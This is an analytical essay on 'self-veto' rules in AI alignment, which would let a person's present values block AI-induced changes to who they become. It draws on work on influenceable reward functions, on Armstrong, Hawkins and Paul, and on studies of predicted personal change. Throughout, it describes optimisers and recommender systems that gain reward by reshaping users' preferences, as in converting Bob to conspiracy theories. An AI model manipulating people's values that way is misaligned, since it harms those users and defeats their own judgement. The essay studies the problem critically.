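# Whether a present self can veto a predicted future self

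## What a veto over one's future self is

A veto over one's future self is a rule that lets a person block futures in which they would become someone they now reject. The idea matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want, because an AI system can change what people want. Most alignment methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that once those preferences change, it becomes unclear what alignment with that person means.

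The difficulty grows with the power of the optimiser, a system that searches possible actions or futures for the one that scores highest on some measure. The highest-scoring way to produce a satisfied person may be to alter the person, who may then approve of the result only because of the alteration. One remedy is to let the present self veto a predicted future self. The present self is the person at the moment of judgement, with their current values and beliefs. The predicted future self is the person the optimiser forecasts they will be if it takes a given course. "Self-veto" here means any rule that excludes a future if the present self, or a model of it, rejects the person they would become. It is not an established term.

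### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that contains most of the problem. At each step, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, but he returns to his original views if the system stops. Each showing is worth −100 by his original values and +100 by his conspiracy-theorist values. Doing nothing is worth +10 a step by his original values and −100 by the changed ones. The figures for doing nothing come from a twin example that the paper describes as mathematically indistinguishable from Bob's.

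Suppose the system scores each moment by the values Bob holds at that moment, which seems natural. Bob still has his original values at the first showing, so it counts −100. He is a conspiracy theorist by the time of every later showing, so each of those counts +100.

| Steps | Constant influence, each step scored by the self living it | Inaction | Constant influence, every step scored by original Bob |
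|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | −300 |

Over H steps, influence totals 100H − 200 and inaction totals 10H, so influence scores lower over one or two steps and higher over three or more, with its lead growing by 90 with each further step. (An appendix table in the same paper lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but by these figures it is optimal only from three steps on, as the main text says.) Such an objective has an influence incentive, meaning that every optimal policy changes how the person's values develop, compared with how they would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over a long period come close to this objective, since a click records what the user wants at that moment, including whatever the system has led them to want.

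Original Bob ranks influence below inaction at every length, as the last column shows, so his ranking contradicts the moment-by-moment score from the third step on. The conspiracy theorist ranks influence higher at every length, and would score three steps of influence at +300 and three steps of inaction at −300. No policy is best by both sets of values, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which Bob should count.

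In the twin example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana rates the nudge at −100, energised Diana rates it at +100, and the remaining numbers match Bob's. Many people would side with original Bob and with energised Diana, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. A self-veto that protects Bob from the conspiracy theories also blocks the nudge that would get Diana to work out.

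### The veto as a constraint

Carroll and colleagues write θ for a person's cognitive state, which is everything in them that affects how they evaluate what happens (preferences, beliefs, emotions). The state at the start is θ₀. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which assigns a number to each combination of a state of the world, an action by the AI and the next state of the world. A policy, π, fixes which action the AI takes in each situation. Under the inaction policy, the AI always does nothing. V(π, θ) is the total reward expected from π when R_θ scores every step, including steps at which the person is no longer in state θ. For original Bob over three steps, V is −300 for constant influence and 30 for inaction.

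The self-veto then reads:

maximise U(π) over all policies π for which V(π, θ₀) ≥ V(inaction, θ₀)

U is whatever objective the designers have chosen, such as the moment-by-moment total that got Bob into trouble. This rule adapts Carroll and colleagues' condition that every self the person could become must rate a policy at least as highly as inaction. It applies that test only to the initial self, a change they do not propose.

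By Bob's original values, each showing is 110 worse than doing nothing. Any course of action with even one showing is therefore worse than inaction, so the constraint permits only inaction, however much the later Bob would gain.

The constraint removes only the futures that the present self refuses, and the choice among the rest still depends on U. Maximising θ₀'s own score would be a stronger rule, because original Bob's values would then determine which future is chosen instead of only ruling some out. The veto also does not forbid all change. Tutoring software and therapy chatbots exist largely to change people, and a student who wants to understand algebra rates a course of lessons above no lessons.

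The scope of the veto depends heavily on the inaction baseline, which is what would happen to the person if the optimiser did nothing. People change without any help from AI, and the baseline includes those changes. If Bob were going to pick up conspiracy theories from his friends anyway, that drift would appear on both sides of the inequality and he would have no veto over it.

It is also not always clear what counts as doing nothing, since a recommender has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues use the content that an upvote-based recommender would show as the default, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. A different default would change which futures the present self could veto.

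### Refusing an outcome and refusing to become someone

The formula expresses a veto on outcomes, but someone who says "I don't want to turn into that" is usually objecting to the change in themselves. R_θ cannot score that change directly, because its inputs are states of the world and actions, not the cognitive state that the person moves into. Carroll and colleagues list this among the limitations of their formalism. A person's view of being influenced enters only indirectly, through the scores of the actions that do the influencing, and they suggest that it may help to let reward functions rate transitions between reward functions. Bob's −100 applies to showing him the theories, not to his conversion, so the score would have been the same if the theories had bored him and left his views intact.

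The distinction matters when good things can make up for bad ones. Suppose the system could also do something useful for Bob, worth +20 a step by his original values. Eleven useful acts followed by one showing total 120, the same as twelve steps of inaction. This course therefore passes the veto, even though Bob ends it as a conspiracy theorist. The useful acts have offset his conversion, though he might have said that no amount of help could make up for it.

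A veto on becoming would work differently. It would need a list of the selves that θ₀ refuses to turn into, and it would exclude any policy with more than a small chance of producing one of them, whatever else the policy brought. (Some tolerance is unavoidable, since almost any course of action carries some chance of almost any change.)

An outcome veto can also allow a change that the person might have refused if asked. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, which his new values score at −10 a step. Present Derek's values score the poet's life highly, so the veto allows the policy, but R_θ₀ does not show whether he wants to become a man who dislikes his own vocation.

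The gap is in the person's ratings, not in U. U, the designers' objective, can depend on the entire history, including the sequence of cognitive states, so the designers could add a heavy penalty for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But that veto would be theirs, and Bob would have no part in it unless they could find out which changes he himself refuses.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start to build limits of this sort. Their "meta-preferences" restrict how a system may change a person over time, such as how far it may shift their preferences or beliefs, or whether it may set their short-term wants against their longer-term values. Where they formalise such a limit, they give it a numerical tolerance and rule out any policy that exceeds it, regardless of the policy's score. One of their limits, reflective endorsement, works in the opposite direction to a self-veto,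 because it assesses a course of events from the standpoint of the person's final cognitive state. The course of events passes if the person at the end would not much prefer some readily available alternative, so this test alone would allow Bob's conversion.

### Four design choices

Anyone building a self-veto would have to decide who judges, what the judge sees, what is being judged, and what happens after a refusal.

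The judge can be the living person or a model of them. Asking the person is simplest, but an optimiser that compares a very large number of futures cannot ask Bob about each one, so a model would probably make most of the judgements. The formula already assumes a model, because Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique infers about how someone in that cognitive state would evaluate things. Existing techniques pick up cravings, moods and mistakes along with values. They may infer, for instance, that somebody prefers to eat the doughnut they had earlier said they did not want. A veto based on such a model might reject a future because Bob was having a bad afternoon when the system took its measurements.

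A model can also aim for what an idealised Bob would want. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, sets out the theory that asking what is right means asking what an idealised version of oneself would want. That version would know all the facts, have considered all the arguments, and have perfect self-knowledge and self-control. It would not share Bob's factual errors, but it might overrule him, and the refusal would then come from someone Bob has never been. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can put a real person into this idealised state or reconstruct it from the biased feedback that real people give.

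How a future self is presented can affect the verdict as much as who is judging. Bob could easily reach one verdict after reading a line of text ("you will believe in conspiracies and be glad of it") and another after an hour's conversation with a simulated later Bob. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) reports that AI-generated future selves influence people's decisions. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when its description gives survival rates instead of mortality rates, although the probabilities are identical. They conclude that eliciting a preference also helps shape it. There may be no neutral way to show Bob his future self.

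Even perfect information has a limit here. Suppose, for example, that X is well off, and we ask what X would want if poor. The judgement X would actually make in poverty, perhaps to put spending ahead of saving, may differ from X's present belief about it, perhaps that they would save. X may also say that, if poor, they would ask their personal accountant for advice, which plainly misunderstands what being poor is like.

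Information can resolve the accountant case, but it cannot turn X's present view into the one X would hold in poverty. Nobody holds that later view yet, and its content depends on how X becomes poor. Medical bankruptcy, alcoholism and one bad investment may leave a person wanting quite different things, so an optimiser that chooses how X becomes poor also chooses X's later view. This is a reason for a self-veto to rely on what X thinks now, after factual errors are corrected. The drawback is that X may still become poor and resent the limits X set when richer.

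Vetoes also differ in what they apply to, which can be the end state, the path or the method. Bob might come to believe in conspiracies after a year of his own reading or after a year of an AI's suggestions, and he might end up exactly the same either way. A veto on end states would treat the two cases alike. A veto on methods could rule out the AI's suggestions but allow the reading. A veto on paths would also cover whatever else happened to Bob during the year.

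The formula above scores the whole path by θ₀'s values, and it covers methods only to the extent that those values rate the system's actions. Kanwal and Tran distinguish more finely between the action a system takes and the way it presents information, frames options or asks for input. Whether an article in Bob's feed changes him might depend on its headline, and anyone defining a veto on methods would have to decide whether it covers headlines.

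After a refusal, the formula removes the policy and the optimiser takes the highest-scoring one left. At least one policy always remains, because inaction cannot score below itself. However, the next-best policy may be nearly identical to the one the present self just refused, and the right to insist on inaction is worth little when doing nothing leads to a terrible outcome. Other versions of the veto could halt the system, ask again with more information, or let the person reconsider after a month, and each would give the optimiser a different set of options.

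### Approving of the self one already is

A veto, in which one self judges another, is easy to confuse with reflexive consistency, in which a self approves of being the self it is. The conspiracy theorist is reflexively consistent, as far as ratings of actions can show. He scores further showings at +100 and inaction at −100, and he would want the system to continue even if he stopped believing. Original Bob is reflexively consistent too, since he prefers to be left as he is. Because reflexive consistency concerns one self at one time, it can't distinguish the two Bobs as a veto can. An optimiser required only to produce people who approve of themselves could therefore convert Bob and still meet the requirement.

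A later self can pass the veto without being reflexively consistent, that is, without approving of itself. Present Derek does not veto the poet he would become, but the poet is averse to the life he has. A designer could require both that the present self not refuse the later one and that the later one approve of itself. Bob's conversion would fail the first requirement, and Derek's career as a poet would probably fail the second.

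## The case for letting the present self decide

### Why approving of oneself is not enough

Both versions of Bob approve of themselves, and so would almost any agent with settled goals. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he foresees that he would then kill people, and by his current values that outcome is very bad. The same reasoning applies whether or not an agent's values are good. A paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, would refuse a modification that made it care about people, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

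Goals like these do not correct themselves. An AI that misunderstands general relativity, loses at poker or crashes on seeing a picture of a dolphin will probably overcome those faults as its general abilities improve, because they hinder it whatever its goals are. Arbital contrasts these faults with wanting paperclips, which greater ability does not remove. Bob's conversion involves both kinds of problem. Better information might correct his false beliefs, but it would not necessarily remove his new liking for conspiracy material, which he sees no reason to lose.

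The range of selves that pass a test of self-approval is therefore huge, and some of the easiest to produce might be among the worst. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gives a reason to think so in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). People reach reflective equilibrium by refining their preferences until those preferences and their views about what to prefer all agree. Very simple preferences get there very easily, as do completely flat ones, which rank nothing above anything else. A Bob who was equally content with any future would find nothing in himself to object to. Armstrong is worried about what a mind might lose by reflecting on itself, but an optimiser seeking a person's self-approval could get it the same way, by flattening or simplifying their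 preferences.

He also treats agreement at the end of the process as a warning sign. If many minds with very different preferences all reach a similar equilibrium, the process has discarded much of what they started with. Suppose Bob, Diana and Derek all became the same placid person. All three would pass a test of self-approval, but nobody could tell from the results what each had been like before.

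Armstrong's post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* traces the trouble to the stopping rule. Someone working towards a consistent morality stops when they no longer have any urge to change it. By then they are judging the morality by its own standards, and the intuitions they began with play no part. Mistakes made along the way then tend to stick. In Armstrong's example, a person is trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom, which is hard, and dropping one of the two values would make it easier. A dropped value is unlikely to come back. Even a small risk of losing a value adds up over a long process. If each round of reflection carried a 1% chance of losing a value for good, the chance of keeping it through 300 rounds would be about 5%.

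Among the remedies Armstrong lists, the closest to a self-veto is making sure that the process does not get too far from its starting point. A veto would allow even a very large change if the person was glad to make it, but it lets them judge the result by their starting values. The person who cared about both cultures and freedom can refuse to become a self who cares about only one of them.

### A verdict the change did not produce

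The main argument for letting the present self decide is that it gives its verdict before the change happens, so the change cannot have shaped that verdict. If the optimiser is good enough at changing people, the later self will approve whether the change was good or bad, so its approval is no evidence that the change was good.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose half of the changes an AI could make to Bob are good for him, by whatever standard is correct, and that the AI can get 99% of the later Bobs to approve in either case. Learning that a later Bob approves leaves the odds at fifty-fifty. Now suppose present Bob is a mediocre judge who accepts 70% of the good changes and 30% of the bad ones. Of the changes he accepts, 70% are good. His mistakes cost him nearly a third of the good changes, but his acceptance at least carries information. (This assumes that the AI is not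 searching for exactly those bad changes that Bob would accept.)

The argument is narrower than it may seem. Bob's present values were also shaped by influence, from his family, from advertising and perhaps from last year's version of the same AI, so they are independent only of the change now on offer. That change hasn't affected his sister or his twenty-year-old self either, so they could also judge it. The present Bob stands out from his sister because it is his life, and from his younger self because he is the most recent Bob the change has not affected.

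Even this independence is easily lost. Armstrong's post warns that someone exploring a potential future world could become so enamoured of it that they overwrite any objections they had. If seeing the future is enough to convert Bob, his verdict afterwards is no better evidence than his later self's.

### Freezing today's values

Some people have defended the priority of present values in a form much stronger than a veto. The simplest defence came in reply to a model of an inconsistent person. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, supposes that somebody has a long-term reward, Rˡ, and a short-term one, Rˢ, for pleasures such as food and drugs. At turn t they try to maximise

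Rₜ = Σ [ (γₗ)^τ · Rˡ(t+τ) + (γₛ)^τ · Rˢ(t+τ) ], summed over τ = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factors γₗ and γₛ determine how quickly each reward loses weight as it gets further away in time. γₛ, which applies to pleasures, is smaller, so pleasures lose weight faster. Because the weights reset at every turn, someone who discounts this way makes long-term plans and then abandons them whenever a pleasure is near. One solution is to freeze the reward, so that today's weights apply at every later turn.

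Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, comments under the post that freezing seems to be the correct answer "by definition". If she follows some reward R and has to design a new agent now, it is rational for her to design one that also follows R, since that design will usually score best under R. Gandhi refuses the pill for the same reason.

This seems right as an account of what an agent would choose at that moment, but the choice can leave later selves much worse off. Armstrong points out that freezing soon becomes equivalent to forgetting the short-term reward. Suppose γₗ is 0.99 and γₛ is 0.5. A long-term good ten turns away then keeps about 90% of its weight today, and a pleasure ten turns away keeps about 0.1%. The frozen agent would give up one unit of pleasure at every turn from the tenth onwards, forever, for a single long-term gain of 0.01 at turn ten, because those lost pleasures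 total only about 0.002 by today's weights. An agent that reached turn ten unfrozen would value the same pleasures at 2 and refuse the trade.

Kosoy's reasoning also works at turn ten, where it supports freezing that turn's weights instead, so it supports whichever self is doing the designing. This makes no difference for an agent whose reward never resets, but Armstrong designed his example around a person whose reward does reset.

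Setting the two discount factors equal would also make the person consistent, but it would greatly inflate the importance of pleasures in their long-term plans. Armstrong also suggests starting from how the person sees themselves. Some people regard their indulgences as sins to stamp out, and freezing is fine for them. Others regard them as quirks and would rather keep roughly as many as before, in effect refusing to become a person without quirks. For them, the new reward should reproduce that way of life.

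### Whose values should govern the future

The same dispute arises for societies. Wireheading means taking over one's own reward signal instead of getting the things the reward was supposed to track. A society that aimed only to have satisfied people could do something similar by producing people who are satisfied with anything. *generalized wireheading*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, responds that "we want the future to satisfy the values of us now", not those of whoever comes later.

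One commenter objects that human values have changed radically over the past hundred years, let alone the past thousand, and that an ethic frozen in time would be a kind of horror. A defender of the post replies that many of our values should change, but that the values we hold for their own sake should direct the changes, and that we want our values to last forever only at some very high level. The defender also suggests that people in the past might have agreed with us after reflection, much as we might come to reject the meat industry.

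The historical objection is weaker against a self-veto than against freezing the ethics of a whole society. Another commenter notes that the people alive today are for practical purposes different people from those alive a century ago, so society's values could have changed without any individual's values changing much. If each person could veto only their own future selves, children could still grow up to disagree with their parents, and most of the past century's moral change could have happened anyway.

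A further comment supports the present self with a thought experiment. Human values alternate forever between a thousand years of valuing freedom and well-being and a thousand years of valuing slavery and the joy of hurting people, unless an AI enforces one set. Hardly anyone would want the AI to adopt each set in turn. This is a good answer to people who think later values deserve to govern simply because they are later. Its weakness is that people in a cruel millennium would use the same reasoning to enforce cruelty.

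These positions rest on the fact that people can assess a decision to change their own values only with the values they hold when they make it. Gandhi can act on his assessment because he decides whether to take the pill. Bob would reject the conspiracy theories just as clearly by his original values, but the AI chooses what he sees according to its own objective. A self-veto would let Bob act on his assessment, as Gandhi can.

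People judge any proposal to improve their values by the values they already have, which may not be good ones. Someone who thinks friendship means never hearing criticism would see learning to value frank friends as a loss of friendship. Some desires also give people more reason to resist change than others. Someone who wants the world to be a certain way in ten years has a reason to keep wanting it, but someone who mainly wants to act decently today has much less at stake in what they will want later. Most people accept that their desires will shift, and object mainly to changes such as indoctrination. A veto, which they can choose not to use, suits this attitude better than a permanent freeze.

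### When the veto arrives too late

The veto blocks the original Bob's conversion. If Bob has already converted, its effect depends on details that hardly matter for the original Bob.

Once Bob is converted, the veto no longer protects his original values. It excludes only courses that score below inaction, and converted Bob rates inaction as the worst course, so it excludes nothing. An optimiser that scored each moment by the values Bob held at that moment would keep showing him the theories, and he would stay converted.

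If the conversion lasted after the system stopped, the veto would protect it. Doing nothing would then leave him a conspiracy theorist, and any attempt to correct his views would fail the test if he rated it below being left alone.

A veto on becoming lists the selves a person refuses to turn into. Converted Bob presumably refuses to turn back into original Bob. In the example, he turns back if the AI does nothing, so his veto would rule out doing nothing and leave only the option of showing him conspiracy theories forever. A rule meant to restrain the AI would then require it to keep influencing him. The designers could always allow inaction, but then Bob's refusal would not stop the change he objects to.

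So a great deal depends on which moment counts as the present. Designers might choose a moment before the AI has had any contact with the person, which would exclude changes in values that the AI itself had caused. It would not exclude changes caused by other people or earlier systems, and a person who grew up with recommender systems might have no moment before AI influence. A defender can reply that a veto is meant to prevent new changes, not to repair old ones. That seems fair, but it means the case for the present self is strongest when the person's starting values are already reasonably good.

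### Derek the poet

In the opposite case, that of the would-be poet, the veto allows a change that the later self regrets. Present Derek does not object to becoming a poet, though he will later rate the life at −10 per step. The constraint does not include the later self's ratings, so the veto would not protect him even if the figure were −10,000.

Derek wants the life even if it won't make him happy, so a bad forecast of his happiness doesn't explain his choice. People often accept misery for something they care about, and an AI that overruled them would be treating their happiness as the only thing that counts.

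Derek may not have accepted that he will stop caring about the ambition and be left with the misery. An unhappy poet has what he wanted only if he still thinks that poetry is worth it. If he is averse to the whole life, he has only what somebody else wanted, even if that somebody was his earlier self. Present Derek might well refuse this prospect if anyone put it to him. In that case, a veto on becoming would protect the later man where a veto on outcomes does not.

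In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong similarly distinguishes preferences about the world, such as wanting GDP to rise, from preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true. He thinks that preferences about identity tend to be more fragile. By default, his proposed method for combining a person's preferences adds up those about the world and combines those about identity in a smoother way, so that none of the identity preferences loses too much. If all preferences were added up, a large enough benefit could outweigh a person's objection to becoming someone else, so his default supports keeping a veto on that change separate from the general score.

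### How a veto differs from maximising

Carroll and colleagues criticise a rule that is easy to mistake for a self-veto. Under this rule, which they call the initial-reward objective, the AI maximises V(π, θ₀), the total reward by the starting self's values. They suggest that one common way of training AI systems may amount to the same rule. Developers learn a model of what a person wants, then train the system to score as highly as possible on it over a long period.

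The veto uses the same quantity, but only as a floor, so a policy passes if it scores at least as well as inaction by θ₀'s values. The policy that scores highest by those values always passes. This is the policy that the initial-reward objective would choose, so any harm it does remains possible under the veto. However, the system would then choose it only if the designers' objective U led it there.

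Carroll and colleagues' first objection is lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of the values a person holds at one moment. They imagine a therapy chatbot that has learned the preferences of a user called Charlie while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximised those preferences would probably encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The case of converted Bob is worse, because if he slipped back to his original views, the best policy by his earlier, converted values would be to influence him again, whatever he now wanted.

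A veto does not require the system to encourage Charlie or to recapture Bob. Leaving Charlie alone always passes the test, and he can change his mind in his own time. But he would lose some help, because a chatbot that challenged his thinking would fail the test if his starting values rated its challenges as worse than having no chatbot. Even if he later came to want those challenges, his starting self could still block them.

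Designers could periodically pass the veto to a more recent version of Charlie. That would help Charlie but would not free Bob, because someone whose values are already locked in may ask to stay as he is. Carroll and colleagues make this point about retraining a reward model at intervals. Periodic transfers would also allow a series of changes, each small enough for the current holder to accept.

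Another objection is that the initial-reward objective can create pressure to change the values it serves, even though it ignores a person's future preferences. Derek's starting values give their highest scores to a life as a poet, but becoming a poet changes his values, so every policy that best serves his starting values also changes them. A veto doesn't create this pressure by itself, because it always allows the system to leave Derek alone. The pressure can still come from U. If U scored each moment by the values Derek held at the time, the poet's −10 a step would count against motivating him to become one. But if U were the number of poems published, motivating him would raise the system's score, and his veto would not prevent it.

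Carroll and colleagues also object that the result can be arbitrarily bad for the later self. The veto doesn't limit this harm either, but it does allow more alternatives. The initial-reward objective favours keeping Derek at his desk for as long as possible, because every further step scores well by his original values. The veto would also allow a plan that made him a poet for five years and then helped him to leave, provided that his original self rated five years of poetry above none. But it wouldn't favour that kinder plan over the endless one. Similarly, the veto wouldn't require anyone to take away the fading pleasures of Armstrong's person, but it would allow this for the same trivial gain.

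### How much growth a veto allows

Defenders of the veto have a good reply to the charge that it keeps people as they are. The initial-reward objective allows only the policies that are best by the starting self's values, whereas the veto allows any policy the present self rates at least as highly as inaction. Some of those policies can lead to selves with opinions the present self does not share. Somebody who values learning for its own sake could accept years of argument without knowing what they would end up believing. But the veto allows only as much change as the present self will tolerate, and it allows original Bob none, because the only alternative to inaction he is offered is conspiracy theories, which he rejects.

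Often, though, the present self has no view to give. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong describes human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and considers the last of these the hardest to deal with. His example is an elected leader who starts to act in an authoritarian way. This is partly tyranny, which people think they should resist, and partly ordinary democratic politics, which they think they should tolerate. Many people have no preference about such a case until they meet one. A predicted future self could be much stranger than a misbehaving politician. The veto formula hides this lack of preference, because R_θ₀ assigns a number to every possible step, including steps the person has never formed a view about.

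Designers would have to decide whether the present self's silence about a predicted change counts as consent. If only actual objections block a change, then the more unfamiliar a future is, the more easily it gets through. If actual approval is required, the person will lose many changes that they would have welcomed after some thought. Armstrong argues for caution because he thinks a large loss is more likely than a large gain where people's preferences are not well defined. He would avoid futures in which our moral categories start to break down. He does not mean this as a case against a hugely transformed future, and a veto that required approval would still allow one if the present self understood it well enough to approve.

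## The case for letting the future self decide

A present self can refuse a change that would have made their own life better. In *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, Jennifer Hawkins (2019) gives the example of Sharon, a talented painter with recurrent major depression. Sharon can't paint when she is depressed, and the illness damages her relationships. She has long comforted herself by thinking that creativity and mental illness go together, and has become rather proud of her depression. A medication would end the depression, but it would also change her personality so that she gave up her artistic career. Hawkins stipulates that Sharon would find other work just as fulfilling, get more done in it, form lasting relationships and look back on the medication as an excellent choice.

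Sharon does not now want the life that medication would give her. She thinks the people around her lead shallow lives, and she is afraid of becoming like them. A self-veto would let her refuse the medication, since she rates that life below the one she has. Hawkins finds it plausible that the change would be good for her anyway, and suspects most readers will agree.

### What is good for the person who lives it

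Hawkins explains the case with what she calls the future-based reasons view. On this view, people have most self-interested reason to choose whichever possible future contains the greatest net welfare for them. Whether something is good for a person at a later time depends on what the person and the world are like then, not on whether an earlier self wanted it.

The view is compatible with hedonism, which defines welfare in terms of happiness and suffering, and with theories that list several goods, such as friendship, achievement and knowledge. But it rules out the theory that things are good for people because they desire them, or would desire them if fully informed. Correcting present Sharon's factual errors would therefore not give her authority over what is good for the later Sharon.

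The case of Derek, the would-be poet, shows the appeal of Hawkins's view. His present self would not veto a miserable future as a poet, because he now wants to be one. But on Hawkins's view, that ambition gives him no self-interested reason to take up a life he will dislike. A drawback of her view is that it excludes the idea that the overall shape of a life affects how good it is. Someone who thinks it matters that Sharon should end her life as the painter she set out to be will therefore reject the framework at the start, and Hawkins does not try to persuade them otherwise.

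The argument is about the later self's welfare, which is distinct from the later self's verdict. Sharon's medicated life is better because she suffers less and has lasting relationships, and her approval of it is a separate stipulation. But an optimiser cannot observe welfare directly, and the obvious way to find out how someone's life is going is to ask them. So the case for letting the future self decide must also assume that people are good judges of their own current lives.

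### Chloe and the cost of starting again

The future-based view is too permissive on its own. Hawkins imagines a scientist who offers a woman called Chloe "the magnificent alteration". It would erase her beliefs, memories and values and adjust her personality, for instance by giving her exactly the degree of extroversion that most often leads to happiness. Chloe's life is already going fairly well, but the altered life would contain far more welfare, so on that view she should accept. Chloe is appalled, and Hawkins shares the intuition that this can't be the best choice for her.

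A self-veto protects Chloe but fails Sharon, and going by future welfare alone does the opposite. Hawkins doubts that appeals to personal identity can distinguish the two cases, and looks instead at how hard it is to start a life again. Someone who has changed radically may have lost their friends, their career and their aptitude for what they used to enjoy, and replacing these takes years.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a person's present life is worth 4 a year and the changed life would be worth 6, but only after three years of rebuilding at −2 a year. Over the H years the person has left, staying the same yields 4H and changing yields 6(H − 3) − 6, which is 6H − 24. Changing is better only if H is greater than 12. This fits Hawkins's remark that starting over makes most sense for the very young, or for people with little to lose. Sharon is young and her illness is undermining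 her relationships, so the change is worth it for her, whereas Chloe would give up a lot.

Hawkins presents this as a promising approach rather than a solution. A powerful optimiser would weaken the approach, because such a system might also be good at rebuilding lives. If it could supply the new friends and career within three months, the break-even point in the example would fall from twelve years to one. The result also depends on the theory of welfare. Hawkins points out that radical change would be justified far more often under simple hedonism than under richer theories, because easy pleasures can be replaced faster than old friendships. She counts this against simple hedonism, but a crude pleasure score is also easier to write into an optimiser's objective than a theory of friendship.

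### Lives that can't be judged in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul gives a different reason to doubt the present self. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also can change what they care about most. Her best-known example is having a first child. Before the child arrives, the parents can't know what parenthood will be like for them, and they can't rely on their present preferences, since parenthood may change those preferences. They therefore lack the information to assign parenthood a value and compare it with remaining childless.

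If Paul is right, a present self may not know what they are refusing. A better forecast would help only partly, because descriptions do not convey the missing knowledge.

Still, people can often judge a future without knowing what it would feel like. Bob can object to holding false beliefs without knowing how it feels to believe in conspiracies, and people can refuse to become cruel without ever having been cruel. Paul's argument is strongest when what matters about a life is how it feels to live it, as may be the case with parenthood. For such choices, she suggests that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Designers of a veto could ask people the same question, and some who would refuse a future described to them might be willing to discover it.

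People living with a severe disability may judge that life differently from people imagining it. Locked-in syndrome leaves people conscious but almost entirely paralysed, often able to communicate only with their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients*, Bruno and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French association for people with the condition. Of the 91 who replied (54%), 65 gave usable ratings of their wellbeing. Forty-seven rated themselves happy and 18 unhappy, and people who had lived with the condition for longer tended to be happier.

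Few healthy people would predict a happy majority, though the survey did not ask any, so it can't show how large their error is. The 72% who were happy may also be unrepresentative. If everyone who did not reply or gave no usable rating was unhappy, the share falls to 28%. People who join an association may be coping better than those who don't, and the survey could not reach anyone who had died, including anyone who had refused further treatment. Even the lower figure would mean that a sizeable minority were happy in a condition that many healthy people would refuse outright. (Whether such a refusal should bind the later patient is a question for the law on advance directives.)

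### How well people foresee their own change

People may also be wrong about how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a popular television show. In their largest study, 7,519 people completed a short personality questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to complete it again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later.

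The study compared people's predictions at one age with the memories of people ten years older. Forty-year-olds, for example, predicted how much they would change by fifty, and fifty-year-olds recalled how much they had changed since forty. Across the age range, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. The same was true of core values, such as the importance of success or security, and of preferences, such as a favourite food or a best friend.

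The older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check this, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate survey in which 3,808 American adults had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where a higher number means less change. Agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. However, the separate survey used a completely different measure of personality, an objection raised in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society.

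Part of the gap between predicted and reported change may come from the way the questions work. Suppose a woman is sure that her extroversion score will move by two points over ten years, but doesn't know in which direction. Her best single guess is no change, so the researchers record a prediction of zero, even though she correctly expects to change by two points. The questions about preferences have a similar flaw. Someone who gives each of five favourites a 40% chance of changing should answer "the same" to all five, although on average two will change. Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to. People could answer that question without predicting a direction, and the gap remained.

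Studies that follow the same people over time have more mixed results. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used a survey of 2,390 American adults in three waves about nine years apart. Participants rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their future ratings. About 36% expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed data from the same survey and found that people did, on average, underestimate how much their life satisfaction would change.

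Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, reproduced that result in their own sample. Ignoring direction, the average predicted change was 0.82 points and the average actual change was 0.97, an underestimate of about 0.15 points on an eleven-point scale. When they took direction into account, people in their thirties, forties and fifties had expected too much improvement, and those in their seventies too much decline. The average underestimate is small, and some of it may be the statistical effect just described, since participants again gave a single best guess. Life satisfaction may also behave differently from personality or values. Culture seems to matter too, since The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found differences in susceptibility between Japanese and American participants.

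A later self who is asked to approve of a change may also not realise how large it was. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* compared people's forecasts and memories with how much they had actually changed in personality, values and performance. On average, people underestimated the change both when predicting it and when remembering it. When predicting, they particularly neglected changes for the worse.

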